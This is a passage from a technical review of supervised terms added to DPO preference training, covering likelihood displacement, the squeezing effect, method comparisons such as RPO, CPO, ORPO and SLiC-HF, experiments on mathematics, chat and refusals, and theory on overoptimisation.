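Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked this directly in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they regularly measured the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and other texts such as unrelated sentences. During DPO, every kind of text they measured became less likely. Paraphrases of the chosen answers fell faster than the chosen answers themselves, so the lost probability had not gone to those paraphrases. They still fell more slowly than paraphrases of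 the rejected answers, which suggests that the models had learned something general about the preference.

The probability had moved to the tokens that were already most likely, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. They looked up the model's most likely next token at each position in a chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO.

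This follows from the softmax function. Suppose a model chooses among four tokens and training lowers the probability of one. The gradient lowers that token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and raises the logit of each other token in proportion to that other token's probability. The logit of a token with a probability of 0.8 therefore rises much more than that of a token with 0.15. The table shows the result of one deliberately large step, with a learning rate of 1.

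| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Token D had only one percentage point to lose, yet A gained nine, mostly from B. Training did not target B, but the model is now much less likely to produce it, even if it is a good continuation. Pushing down A, the most likely token, would instead make every other token more likely. The source of the rejected answers therefore matters. Answers written by another model probably contain many tokens like D, while those written by the model in training contain more tokens like A.

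DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. At the first word where the two answers differ, the context is still the same for both. If B continues the chosen answer and D the rejected one, the two pushes cancel on A and C, and B's probability rises to 0.33. After that word the contexts differ. In the context of the rejected answer, nothing offsets the downward push, and probability moves to the words that were already most likely. The same parameters also produce the chosen answer, so the change can spread to similar contexts there. Ren and Sutherland prove the effect for a simple classifier but rely on the measurements for language models.

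A supervised term reverses the squeeze in the context of the chosen answer. It raises B's logit and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, so A's logit falls the most. It has no direct effect in the context of the rejected answer, where the problem begins.

Other remedies change how training pushes answers down. Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. Two other language models judged its answers worse than the baseline's before DPO but better after it. Yan and colleagues propose a smaller $\beta$ for the rejected answer than for the chosen one, but if it is too small, the method starts to behave like SFT. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty on the answer that the reference policy produces when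 it always picks the most likely token. By the arithmetic in the table, pushing down such an answer should spread probability widely, but the answer may have been good.

A supervised term leaves the downward push in place, and removing that push altogether would probably go too far. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, attributes the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that already have low probability under the model but still produce a large gradient. On this account, preference training needs to control that gradient but is not inherently flawed. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's upward and downward pushes and finds that the downward push may help the model generalise beyond its training data.

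### Six ways to add the term

Supervised training on the chosen answers alone would not teach a model to prefer them to the rejected ones. When Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model only on chosen answers in *ORPO*, the rejected answers also became more likely, sometimes more so than the chosen ones. Pang and colleagues saw the same rise with a much larger model. Both groups therefore combine a supervised loss with one that separates chosen from rejected answers, as do several other teams.

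In the formulas below, $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and $n_w$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer. For ORPO, $o_w$ and $o_l$ are the odds $P/(1-P)$ of the two answers, where $P$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Anchored text |
|---|---|---|
| DPO+NLL | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)) - \alpha\,\ell_w/n_w$ | Chosen answers, mostly the model's own correct solutions |
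| RPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$ | Answers from a baseline policy |
| DPO-Positive | $-\log\sigma(\beta[\Delta_w-\Delta_l-\lambda\max(0,-\Delta_w)])$ | Chosen answers, but only below their reference probability |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l)) - \ell_w$ | Chosen translations |
| ORPO | $-\ell_w/n_w - \lambda\log\sigma(\log(o_w/o_l))$ | Chosen answers |
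| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\,\delta-\ell_w+\ell_l) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{target}}\mid x)$ | A human-written reference or the model's best-ranked sample |

Pang and colleagues' method, DPO+NLL, adds a human-written solution to the correct ones in case the model finds none itself. Liu and colleagues derive RPO from a worst-case view of the reward. Its baseline policy can supply either the chosen answers from the dataset or the starting model's own answers. With the chosen answers, RPO is nearly the same as DPO+NLL. With the model's own answers, the supervised term is, up to a constant, a forward KL penalty towards the starting model, so it helps keep likely what the model would have written instead of what people preferred.

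Five of these methods keep training the model to raise the probability of their anchored text, however likely it has become. DPO-Positive (Pal et al., 2024) adds a penalty only when the chosen answer falls below its reference probability. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), the penalty's weight $\lambda$ ranges from 5 to 500. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty raises the loss from 0.153 to 1.10 in the outcome where the chosen answer's log-probability falls from −20 to −25. When the chosen answer rises to −18, the loss stays at 0.153, and it would be the same if the two answers ended at −10 and −30. A supervised term that always applied would favour −10 over −18. The threshold avoids training the model to imitate chosen answers more and more closely, which is useful if they are only slightly better than the rejected ones.

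DPO-Positive has a weakness that a separate supervised term does not share. Its penalty sits inside the sigmoid function, so below the reference probability the push on the chosen answer is

$$\beta(1+\lambda)\,\sigma(-h), \qquad h = \beta\big[(1+\lambda)\Delta_w - \Delta_l\big]$$

With $\lambda = 5$, the upward push on the chosen answer is six times the downward push on the rejected one. But both vanish if the rejected answer becomes unlikely enough, even if the chosen answer is still below its reference probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly criticises the loss for still having an optimum in which the rejected answer has zero probability and the chosen answer has any nonzero probability. It also claims that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen answer's probability approaches zero. That depends on the scale, because in the example above a fall of 5 in log-probability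 raises the loss sevenfold, although it averages only 0.25 per token over 20 tokens.

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) puts the threshold on the preference loss instead. Training stops pushing the two answers apart once their log-probabilities differ by $\delta$, which is set to 1. In the worked example, the reference policy already separates the answers by 2, so only the supervised term would be active. The threshold limits how far training can push down a rejected answer, so it should also limit squeezing. The supervised term is meant to keep the model close to its starting point, like a KL penalty but without a second copy of the model in memory.

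CPO and ORPO also do without a reference policy. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) introduced CPO for machine translation. It replaces the reference policy in DPO with a uniform distribution, which cancels out, and adds a constraint that keeps the forward KL divergence from the distribution of chosen translations to the model small. This constraint becomes the supervised term. The rejected translations are often good ones with minor flaws, so the two translations in a pair may have much in common. Their gradients are then likely to overlap, and without a supervised term the probability of the chosen translation could easily fall along with that of the rejected one.

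ORPO makes supervised training the main objective and the preference loss a small correction, reversing the usual balance. Hong and colleagues use weights of 0.1 to 0.25 on the preference loss for their larger models. If both answers in the worked example have 20 tokens and the weight is 0.1, the initial upward push on the chosen answer is about 15 times the downward push on the rejected one. In DPO+NLL with $\alpha = 1$, the upward push is only twice the downward push. ORPO should therefore be much less prone to likelihood displacement, but it depends far more on the quality of the chosen answers.

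## When does the supervised term help preference training, and when does it hurt?

A supervised term can keep chosen answers probable without improving the model's own answers. To find out whether it improves them, a trainer has to run preference training on the same pairs with and without the term and compare the two models' answers to new prompts. Published comparisons give conflicting results, even on the same mathematics benchmarks.

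### A large gain in mathematics

Pang and colleagues made this comparison in the first round of training Llama-2-70B-Chat. The model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The researchers paired solutions that reached the right final answer with solutions that did not, producing 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They ran similar experiments on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows percentage accuracy on the test questions.

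| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with supervised term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

The term added 11.3 points to DPO on GSM8K, 5.3 on MATH and 2.0 on ARC. With test sets of this size, the standard error of such a difference is about 1.8 points on GSM8K, 0.7 on MATH and 1.5 on ARC. The first two gains are therefore too large to come from the choice of test questions, but the gain on ARC could be chance. (These figures treat the two scores as independent and ignore variation between training runs.)

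Supervised training before preference training did not replace the supervised term. On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the accuracy of a model already trained on the correct solutions from 65.2 to 60.3 per cent. DPO with the term reached 73.1 per cent, whether or not the model had first been trained on those solutions.

On MATH, most of the benefit came from imitating correct solutions. SFT on those solutions raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and DPO with the supervised term raised it by 5.2, so learning from incorrect solutions added about one point, compared with nearly eight on GSM8K.

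Likelihood displacement can't fully explain the gains. Under plain DPO, correct solutions became less probable on GSM8K, but on MATH their log-probability rose slightly, and accuracy was still no better than before training. Adding the supervised term raised the log-probability much further. This suggests that, besides preventing a decline, the term taught the model to imitate its own correct solutions.

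Pang and colleagues kept the supervised term in all later rounds, in which the model wrote new solutions and trained on them. Accuracy on GSM8K rose to 78.0, 81.1 and then 81.6 per cent. They did not run these rounds without the term, so they measured its benefit only in the first round.

### A loss in mathematics

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) report the opposite result in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, where the same term made their models less accurate. Their models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and solve problems by writing Python code, running it and reading the output, for up to six rounds. The researchers adapted DPO to this setting by excluding the interpreter's output from the loss.

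Neither the type of task nor the source of the answers explains the difference, because both were similar. Both teams tested on GSM8K and MATH and built their training problems from those datasets. In both cases, the model being trained wrote nearly all the solutions, and the teams judged each solution by its final answer.

The teams differed in how well DPO worked without the term:

| Accuracy, per cent | GSM8K | MATH |
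|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat after SFT | 65.2 | 16.8 |
| The same model after DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B after SFT | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| The same model after one round of DPO | 81.5 | 49.1 |

Plain DPO made Pang and colleagues' model worse and Xiong and colleagues' model better. On ARC, where plain DPO also improved on SFT, adding the supervised term gained only 1.3 points over the better of the two DPO runs. The term helped most where preference training was undoing what the model had learned in supervised training. A developer can easily check for this by comparing a model's accuracy before and after plain DPO.

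The amount of supervised training beforehand may help explain why DPO did damage in one case and not in the other. Xiong and colleagues first trained on 510,000 solutions written by another model, Mixtral, and stopped when accuracy levelled off, which left little to gain from further imitation. When they trained Gemma further on its own correct solutions, accuracy on GSM8K rose by only 1.7 points, compared with 9.6 points for Llama-2. But prior training can't be the only factor, because the supervised term also helped Pang and colleagues' model after SFT.

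The length of training may also matter. Xiong and colleagues usually got their best model after 150 to 600 steps of 32 pairs, or at most about one pass through the data. Pang and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 steps of 16 pairs, or about one and a half passes, at a higher learning rate. Longer DPO training has more time to lower the probability of rejected answers and, with it, the probability of chosen ones. Stopping early might therefore partly replace a supervised term. However, Pang and colleagues also chose their checkpoints by accuracy on held-out problems, so they too could have stopped early.

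Neither explanation accounts for the harm the term does when it isn't needed. A plausible reason is that each round of training needs fresh solutions, some right and some wrong, and the term concentrates probability on solutions the model has already found, which leaves fewer new ones to learn from. In Pang and colleagues' experiments on ARC, the number of usable pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000 because the model made too few mistakes, so greater accuracy accounts for at least part of the fall. Xiong and colleagues took a third of each round's samples from an earlier version of the model to keep the solutions varied.

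### Little difference in chat

Replies in general conversation can't be checked against a correct final answer. Yuan, Yu and colleagues tested the supervised term in this setting in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), using a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters and the UltraFeedback dataset, which has about 61,000 pairs of replies to general prompts. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 judges whether a model's reply is better than one written by GPT-4.

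The researchers tried anchor weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.5, the supervised term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. They stopped there so that the term would restrain training without dominating it. The best weight was 0.03. The table compares this setting with plain DPO and with their own method, HyPO.

| Per cent | Win rate, adjusted for length | Raw win rate | Pairs ranked correctly |
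|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9 |
| DPO with supervised term | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3 |
| HyPO | 28.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 |

The adjustment corrects for the judge's bias towards long replies. The last column gives the share of held-out pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the chosen reply than to the rejected one.

The gain of 1.8 points probably overstates the benefit. Yuan and colleagues chose the weight with the highest AlpacaEval score from five runs, so some of the gain could be due to chance. The raw win rate did not change, and its standard error is about 1.5 points with AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

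HyPO has no supervised term and addresses pairs in which the reference policy prefers the rejected reply. DPO rewards a model for improving on the reference policy, so it gives a pair less weight once the model has improved, even if the model still prefers the rejected reply. Suppose that the reference policy gives the rejected reply a log-probability 3 higher than the chosen one, and that training has narrowed the gap to 1. With $\beta = 1$, DPO gives the pair 12 per cent of the maximum weight. HyPO treats the reference policy as having no preference between the two replies, which keeps the weight at 73 per cent. Such pairs are common. A reference policy used by Yuan and colleagues preferred the rejected reply in about 45 per cent of pairs, even though it had already been through preference training.

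HyPO's larger gain suggests that the model's main weakness on this dataset was in ranking chosen replies above rejected ones. A supervised term does little to fix this, because it tends to raise the probability of both replies.

The supervised term's weight doesn't seem to explain why the term had so much less effect in chat than in mathematics. Pang and colleagues tried weights from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1, about 33 times the best weight in Yuan and colleagues' chat experiment. But Yuan and colleagues apparently used a $\beta$ ten times smaller, so relative to DPO's initial gradient, their term was only about three times weaker for answers of equal length.

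The quality of the chosen answers is a likelier cause. A correct solution to a mathematics problem is worth imitating, especially for a model that gets nearly half of them wrong. The chosen reply in a chat dataset only has to be better than one other reply, so it may still be mediocre. The supervised term was least useful on ARC, possibly for the same reason. A random guess is right a quarter of the time there, so some of the chosen solutions reach the right letter by luck, despite bad reasoning. But plain DPO was already doing well on ARC, which could also explain the result.

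Comparisons between whole methods fit the view that imitation has limited value in chat. Yuan and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with CPO and SLiC-HF, both of which include a supervised term. CPO had an adjusted win rate of 13.1 per cent and SLiC-HF 11.6, compared with 22.6 for DPO and 27.3 for SimPO, which has neither a reference policy nor a supervised term. When they started from a version of Mistral that could already follow instructions, CPO matched DPO on the adjusted win rate (34.9 against 35.1) and beat it on the raw one (39.9 against 31.4). These comparisons are less well controlled because the methods differ in other ways too, so the supervised term may not explain the gaps.

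### When lost probability goes to the opposite answer

Displacement may do little harm in chat. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note that DPO has often made models better at following general instructions, and infer that displacement is often benign in such settings. They call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse replies.

They produced catastrophic displacement with a single training example, in which the model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. After brief supervised training on the chosen words, they used DPO to teach OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they taught Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never"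 became more likely. Limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples and the length of answers, which earlier researchers had blamed for displacement, cannot explain a failure with one prompt and one-word answers.

The cause lies in how models represent words. A language model stores a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$. It computes the token's logit by multiplying this vector with a hidden embedding, a vector that summarises the text so far. During DPO on a pair of one-token answers, the log-probability of any other token $z$ changes at a rate proportional to

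$$W_z\cdot\big(W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\big)$$

plus an amount that is the same for all such tokens. Suppose, as a simplification, that each vector had only one coordinate, which measured how negative a word is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and "Nope", and 1.5 for "Never". Preferring "No" to "Yes" gives a difference of 2, so "Nope" gains a great deal. Preferring "No" to "Never" gives a difference of −0.5. This favours "Yes" (+0.5) over "Nope" (−0.5), because from the model's point of view the training example asks for less negativity.

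For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. They call it the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model computes as it predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition under which a gradient step on one pair lowers the chosen answer's likelihood, $g_w\cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2$, with embeddings in place of gradients. Embeddings take much less compute, since one pass over the dataset scores every pair. The score is an approximation, because its derivation assumes that training can adjust each embedding freely and replaces a set of varying coefficients with 1.

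To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher the scores in a group, the more the likelihood of the chosen answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Two simpler measures of similarity did not predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and the similarity of their final embeddings.

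The score also depends on the lengths of the two answers. If every embedding were the same unit vector, the score for preferred and rejected answers with $n_w$ and $n_l$ tokens would be $n_w(n_l - n_w)$, which is positive whenever the rejected answer is longer. Real embeddings differ, but their inner products are nearly always positive, so high-scoring pairs often have a long rejected answer. Razin and colleagues used a length-adjusted score when they filtered data, to avoid simply selecting pairs by length.

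### Refusals

Razin and colleagues then trained two instruction-following models to refuse harmful requests. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a safety test, the model wrote two answers, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was the preferred answer. If both were of the same type, a general reward model chose between them. The only goal of training was to produce refusals, but they became less common. On the training requests, the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

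The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70 per cent of the pairs both answers were refusals. Most of the training therefore taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, and probability moved from refusals to compliance.

Adding a supervised term prevented the fall in refusal rates, but filtering the data worked better. Refusal rates rose further when Razin and colleagues trained with plain DPO on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. They got similar results when they kept up to 15 per cent, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

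The filter probably works better because of which pairs it keeps. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tend to have higher scores than pairs with one of each, so filtering leaves a larger share of pairs that contrast refusing with complying. The supervised term removes no pairs, so when both answers comply with a harmful request, it trains the model to write the chosen one, which is also harmful. A developer with labelled answers could try simply discarding every pair with two refusals or two non-refusals.

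Refusal rate is a narrow measure of success, since a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. In Ruellan's experiments, supervised training on refusals and helpful answers together made models refuse far more harmless requests. Razin and colleagues' comparison shows which remedy best restores refusals to harmful requests, but a developer would also need to check how useful each one leaves the model.

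Their experiment also suggests that the need for a supervised term may depend on who wrote the answers. When they trained on answers that various other models had written and people had labelled, plain DPO raised the likelihood of the chosen answers and refusals did not collapse. Pang and colleagues, whose own pairs came almost entirely from the model in training, thought it unclear whether the term would be necessary for answers from elsewhere. The small gain on UltraFeedback, whose replies come from many models, is consistent with the term mattering less for such answers.

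The squeezing effect, however, is probably stronger when another model wrote the rejected answer, which favours using the trained model's own answers. The risk with two answers from the same model is that they tend to resemble each other. Which risk is greater depends on the pairs. Similarity mattered more in the refusal experiment, but the answers from other models also had human labels and may have differed more clearly, so their source may not be the reason they worked.

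### Losses on other tasks

A supervised term can work as designed while the model gets worse at something else. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured this on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that worked with company filings. Yuan trained it on 549 preference pairs with a version of DPO that divides log-probabilities by length, plus a supervised term with a weight of 0.5. In 378 pairs, the chosen answer was a detailed analysis and the rejected one was a shortened copy without its figures and dates. In the other 171, the two answers were tool calls that differed only in the tool's name.

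Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested the model on three tasks of 160 items each. In extraction, the model copied a company's ticker symbol, a section number and a date into a fixed format. In JSON calls, it named a tool and supplied the arguments. In routing, it replied with one of five category labels.

| | Extraction | JSON calls | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the preference data | No | Yes | No |
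| Accuracy before, per cent | 97.5 | 98.8 | 93.8 |
| Accuracy after, per cent | 97.0 | 95.2 | 63.6 |
| Change, points | −0.55 | −3.52 | −30.16 |
| Change in log-probability of the correct answer, per token | −0.15 | −1.04 | −1.47 |

The loss on routing ranged from 17 to 45 points across the eight seeds. Before running six of those seeds, Yuan committed to treating changes within 5 points as no meaningful loss. Extraction met that standard and routing clearly failed it. For JSON calls, the average change was within the limit, but one of the two confidence intervals reached −5.3.

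The chosen answers in the preference data stayed about equally probable throughout training. At least 96 per cent of the growth in the margin between chosen and rejected answers came from pushing the rejected answers down. The average token in a rejected answer became about a million times less probable when measured with the compressed 4-bit weights used in training, or several hundred times with the uncompressed base model. The correct answers to the test items, which the supervised term did not include, also became less probable.

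Whether a task appeared in the preference data did not predict how well the model retained it. Extraction was preserved even though it did not appear, while accuracy on JSON calls fell slightly although they did. In 35 of the 45 JSON errors, the model named the right tool but the wrong company. The training pairs contrasted only the tool's name, so DPO did not reward getting the company right.

Yuan suggests that tasks suffer more when their format is less like the long analytical answers that dominate the preference data. Routing differs most, because its replies are a single label. Extraction also requires a short, fixed format, but familiar material may have protected it, since at least half of its items concerned a company and section that the preference data also covered.

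Another possible explanation is how the model had learned each task. The supervised training before DPO included routing labels and JSON calls but nothing in the extraction format, so the model must have relied on more general abilities for extraction. A convention learned from a few hundred examples could be easier to overwrite than those abilities. Some routing errors fit this explanation. About midway through training, a fifth of the model's replies were invented labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". By the end, that share had halved, but the model more often chose a wrong category from the real list. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

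Scoring can also make performance appear to drop. At the same midpoint, extraction accuracy was 62 per cent under exact matching, mostly because replies gave the section as "1" instead of "Item 1". Accuracy was 99 per cent once Yuan accepted both.

Yuan did not train a model without the supervised term, so it is unclear whether the term limited the drops in performance or made them worse. It could have made them worse because it trained the model to write long analyses. Routing accuracy had already fallen by nearly 9 points after 20 of the 180 training steps, when the margin was still small. The high, constant learning rate may have caused that early drop, rather than the preference loss or the supervised term in particular.

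## Does theory show that the supervised term prevents overoptimisation?

Theory shows that the supervised term prevents overoptimisation, but only under an assumption that language models may not satisfy. Liu and colleagues proved that DPO with a supervised term learns a policy nearly as good as any policy that the preference data cover well, if the set of possible reward functions is roughly convex. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example without convexity in which the same objective fails at every weight on the supervised term. Both analyses assume a fixed dataset, labellers whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and training that finds the exact optimum.

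### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues attribute overoptimisation to answers that the preference data do not cover, because a fitted reward function will give some of these too high a reward by chance. They therefore judge each policy by the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well, an approach called pessimism.

Let $\mathcal{L}(r)$ be the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, which measures how badly a reward function $r$ fits the comparisons. From a set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible reward functions, the learner finds

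$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r\in\mathcal{F}}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]-\eta\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

Here $y$ is an answer from $\pi$, and $y'$ is an answer from a fixed baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$, such as the distribution of chosen answers. The objective needs a baseline because preferences reveal only differences between rewards. The coefficient $\eta$ sets the degree of pessimism. When $\eta$ is small, the minimising reward function fits the data almost as well as possible, but as $\eta$ grows, it can fit slightly worse if it gives the policy a lower score.

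Solving this problem directly would mean finding a new worst-case reward function for every candidate policy, which is impractical for a language model. Liu and colleagues turn it into an ordinary loss in four steps:

1. They swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the reward function comes first and the policy responds to it.
2. For a fixed $r$, the best policy $\pi_r$ is the known solution on which DPO is based, with $Z_r(x)$ as its normalising factor. Its expected reward minus the KL penalty equals $\beta\log Z_r(x)$, averaged over prompts.
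3. This leaves a minimisation over $r$ alone, of $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y')]+\mathcal{L}(r)$.
4. They rewrite the reward in terms of its policy, as in DPO. The terms in $Z_r$ cancel, and $\mathcal{L}(r)$ becomes the DPO loss.

Up to a constant, the result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]$$

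The comparison with the baseline reduces to the supervised term. The least favourable reward function gives the baseline's answers a high reward relative to the policy's, and in DPO a higher reward means a higher probability, so the baseline's answers become more probable. The anchor weight is $\eta\beta$.

### What the guarantee requires

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward and $n$ the number of preference pairs. With $\beta=1/\sqrt{n}$ and a suitable $\eta$, the solution of the original maximin problem satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

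$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]}{4\sqrt{n}}$$

Rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $\iota$ grows with the complexity of $\mathcal{F}$. The policy $\pi$ is any policy being compared with the learned one, and $C$ measures how poorly the data cover it. A reward function's error on a pair of answers is its error in the difference between their rewards. $C$ is the largest ratio, over all reward functions in $\mathcal{F}$, of the average error on pairs from $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ to the root-mean-square error on pairs from the dataset. If $\pi$ often gives answers that the data lack, a reward function can fit the data well and still be badly wrong about $\pi$'s answers, so $C$ is large.

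The data needs to cover only the comparison policy well. Huang and colleagues point out that guarantees for methods without pessimism typically require the data to cover every policy that training could produce.

In the proof, a wrong reward function with error $\Delta$ on the data can distort the comparison by at most $C\Delta$, but its expected loss on the data rises by at least an amount proportional to $\Delta^2$. The rise in loss outweighs the distortion once $\Delta$ is large enough, so the worst case is limited to an amount proportional to $C^2\eta$, where $\eta$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Since $\beta$ shrinks at the same rate, the anchor weight $\eta\beta$ shrinks as $1/n$, and in this theory the supervised term matters most when preference data are scarce.

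The bound shows how the shortfall decreases with more data but gives little indication of its actual size. With 60,000 pairs, $C=1$ and $\iota^2=10$, and ignoring the KL term, the bound is about 0.22 for a reward range of 1. For a range of 5, it is about 350, although the shortfall can't exceed 5. A five-point difference in reward means that labellers prefer the higher-reward answer 99.3 per cent of the time, which is not unusual when one answer is good and the other is terrible. $\iota^2=10$ is also far too low for a large neural network. The bound grows exponentially with the reward range because of the Bradley–Terry model, and Huang and colleagues' own guarantee contains a similar exponential factor.

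### An example in which the supervised term fails

The guarantee above is for the maximin problem. It applies to the practical loss only if the swap in step 1 is valid. Liu and colleagues prove that the swap is valid when $\mathcal{F}$ is "convex-like". The simplest way to meet this condition is for $\mathcal{F}$ to contain the average of any two of its reward functions.

Huang and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with an example that, at its core, has one prompt and four possible answers. A safe answer has a reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two rare answers, A and B, each have a probability of $1/(2n)$, and a worthless answer makes up the rest. The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains two reward functions. The first gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and the second does the reverse. The first is the true reward function.

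The dataset consists of $n$ pairs drawn from the reference policy. The probability that neither A nor B appears in it is $(1-1/n)^{2n}$, which is 6.25 per cent for two pairs and approaches 13.5 per cent as $n$ grows. In that case the two reward functions fit the data equally well, so DPO has two equally good solutions, one favouring A and the other B.

The supervised term does not break the tie between the two solutions, whatever the anchor weight. If its texts are the chosen answers in the dataset, they include only the safe answer and the worthless one, and both solutions give these the same probabilities. If its texts come from the reference policy, A and B are equally common among them, so the term again has the same value for both solutions.

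The table works through the case of 100 pairs with $\beta=0.1$, the value that Liu and colleagues' theorem prescribes for that number. In the second and fourth rows, the tie goes the wrong way and training uses the reward function that favours B. ($\chi$PO is Huang and colleagues' alternative to DPO.)

| Policy | Safe | A | B | Worthless | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.490 | 0.255 |
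| DPO, with or without supervised term | 0.401 | 0.000 | 0.596 | 0.003 | 0.201 |
| Maximin policy | 0.974 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.497 |
| $\chi$PO | 0.934 | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.467 |

DPO ends up worse than no training. It also causes likelihood displacement, since both answers in the data become less probable. The supervised term can't prevent this displacement.

Huang and colleagues assume that the tie is broken in favour of the bad answer. If it were broken at random, the cases where the good answer was chosen would have an average reward of 0.80, which would almost exactly offset the cases where the bad one was chosen. The failure would still occur, with half the probability, but the average reward would be about the same as for always giving the safe answer. This result depends on there being only two rare answers. If there were three and only one was good, a random choice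 would be wrong two times in three, and the average reward would fall to about 0.4.

A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy from favouring B but causes a different loss. The odds of B against the safe answer start at 1 to $n$. B appears to be worth half a point more, so DPO multiplies these odds by $e^{1/(2\beta)}$. The odds stay below even only if $\beta$ is above $1/(2\log n)$. To show that such values also do badly, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which one answer is only slightly better than the others. With a large $\beta$, the policy stays too close to the reference policy to choose that answer consistently.

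In the full example with both prompts, the average reward is at least 1/16 below the safe policy's when $\beta$ is at most $1/(2\log n)$. For larger $\beta$, the gap is at least $\log 2/(16\log n)$. Halving this second bound requires squaring the number of pairs, for instance from 10,000 to 100 million, whereas a bound proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ halves with four times as many pairs.

### Why the two results are compatible

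The choice of $\beta$ does not explain why the two results differ. For any dataset of at least 75 pairs, Liu and colleagues' choice of $1/\sqrt{n}$ lies in the range where Huang and colleagues prove a constant shortfall. Coverage does not explain the difference either, because the safe answer makes up half of the reference policy's output.

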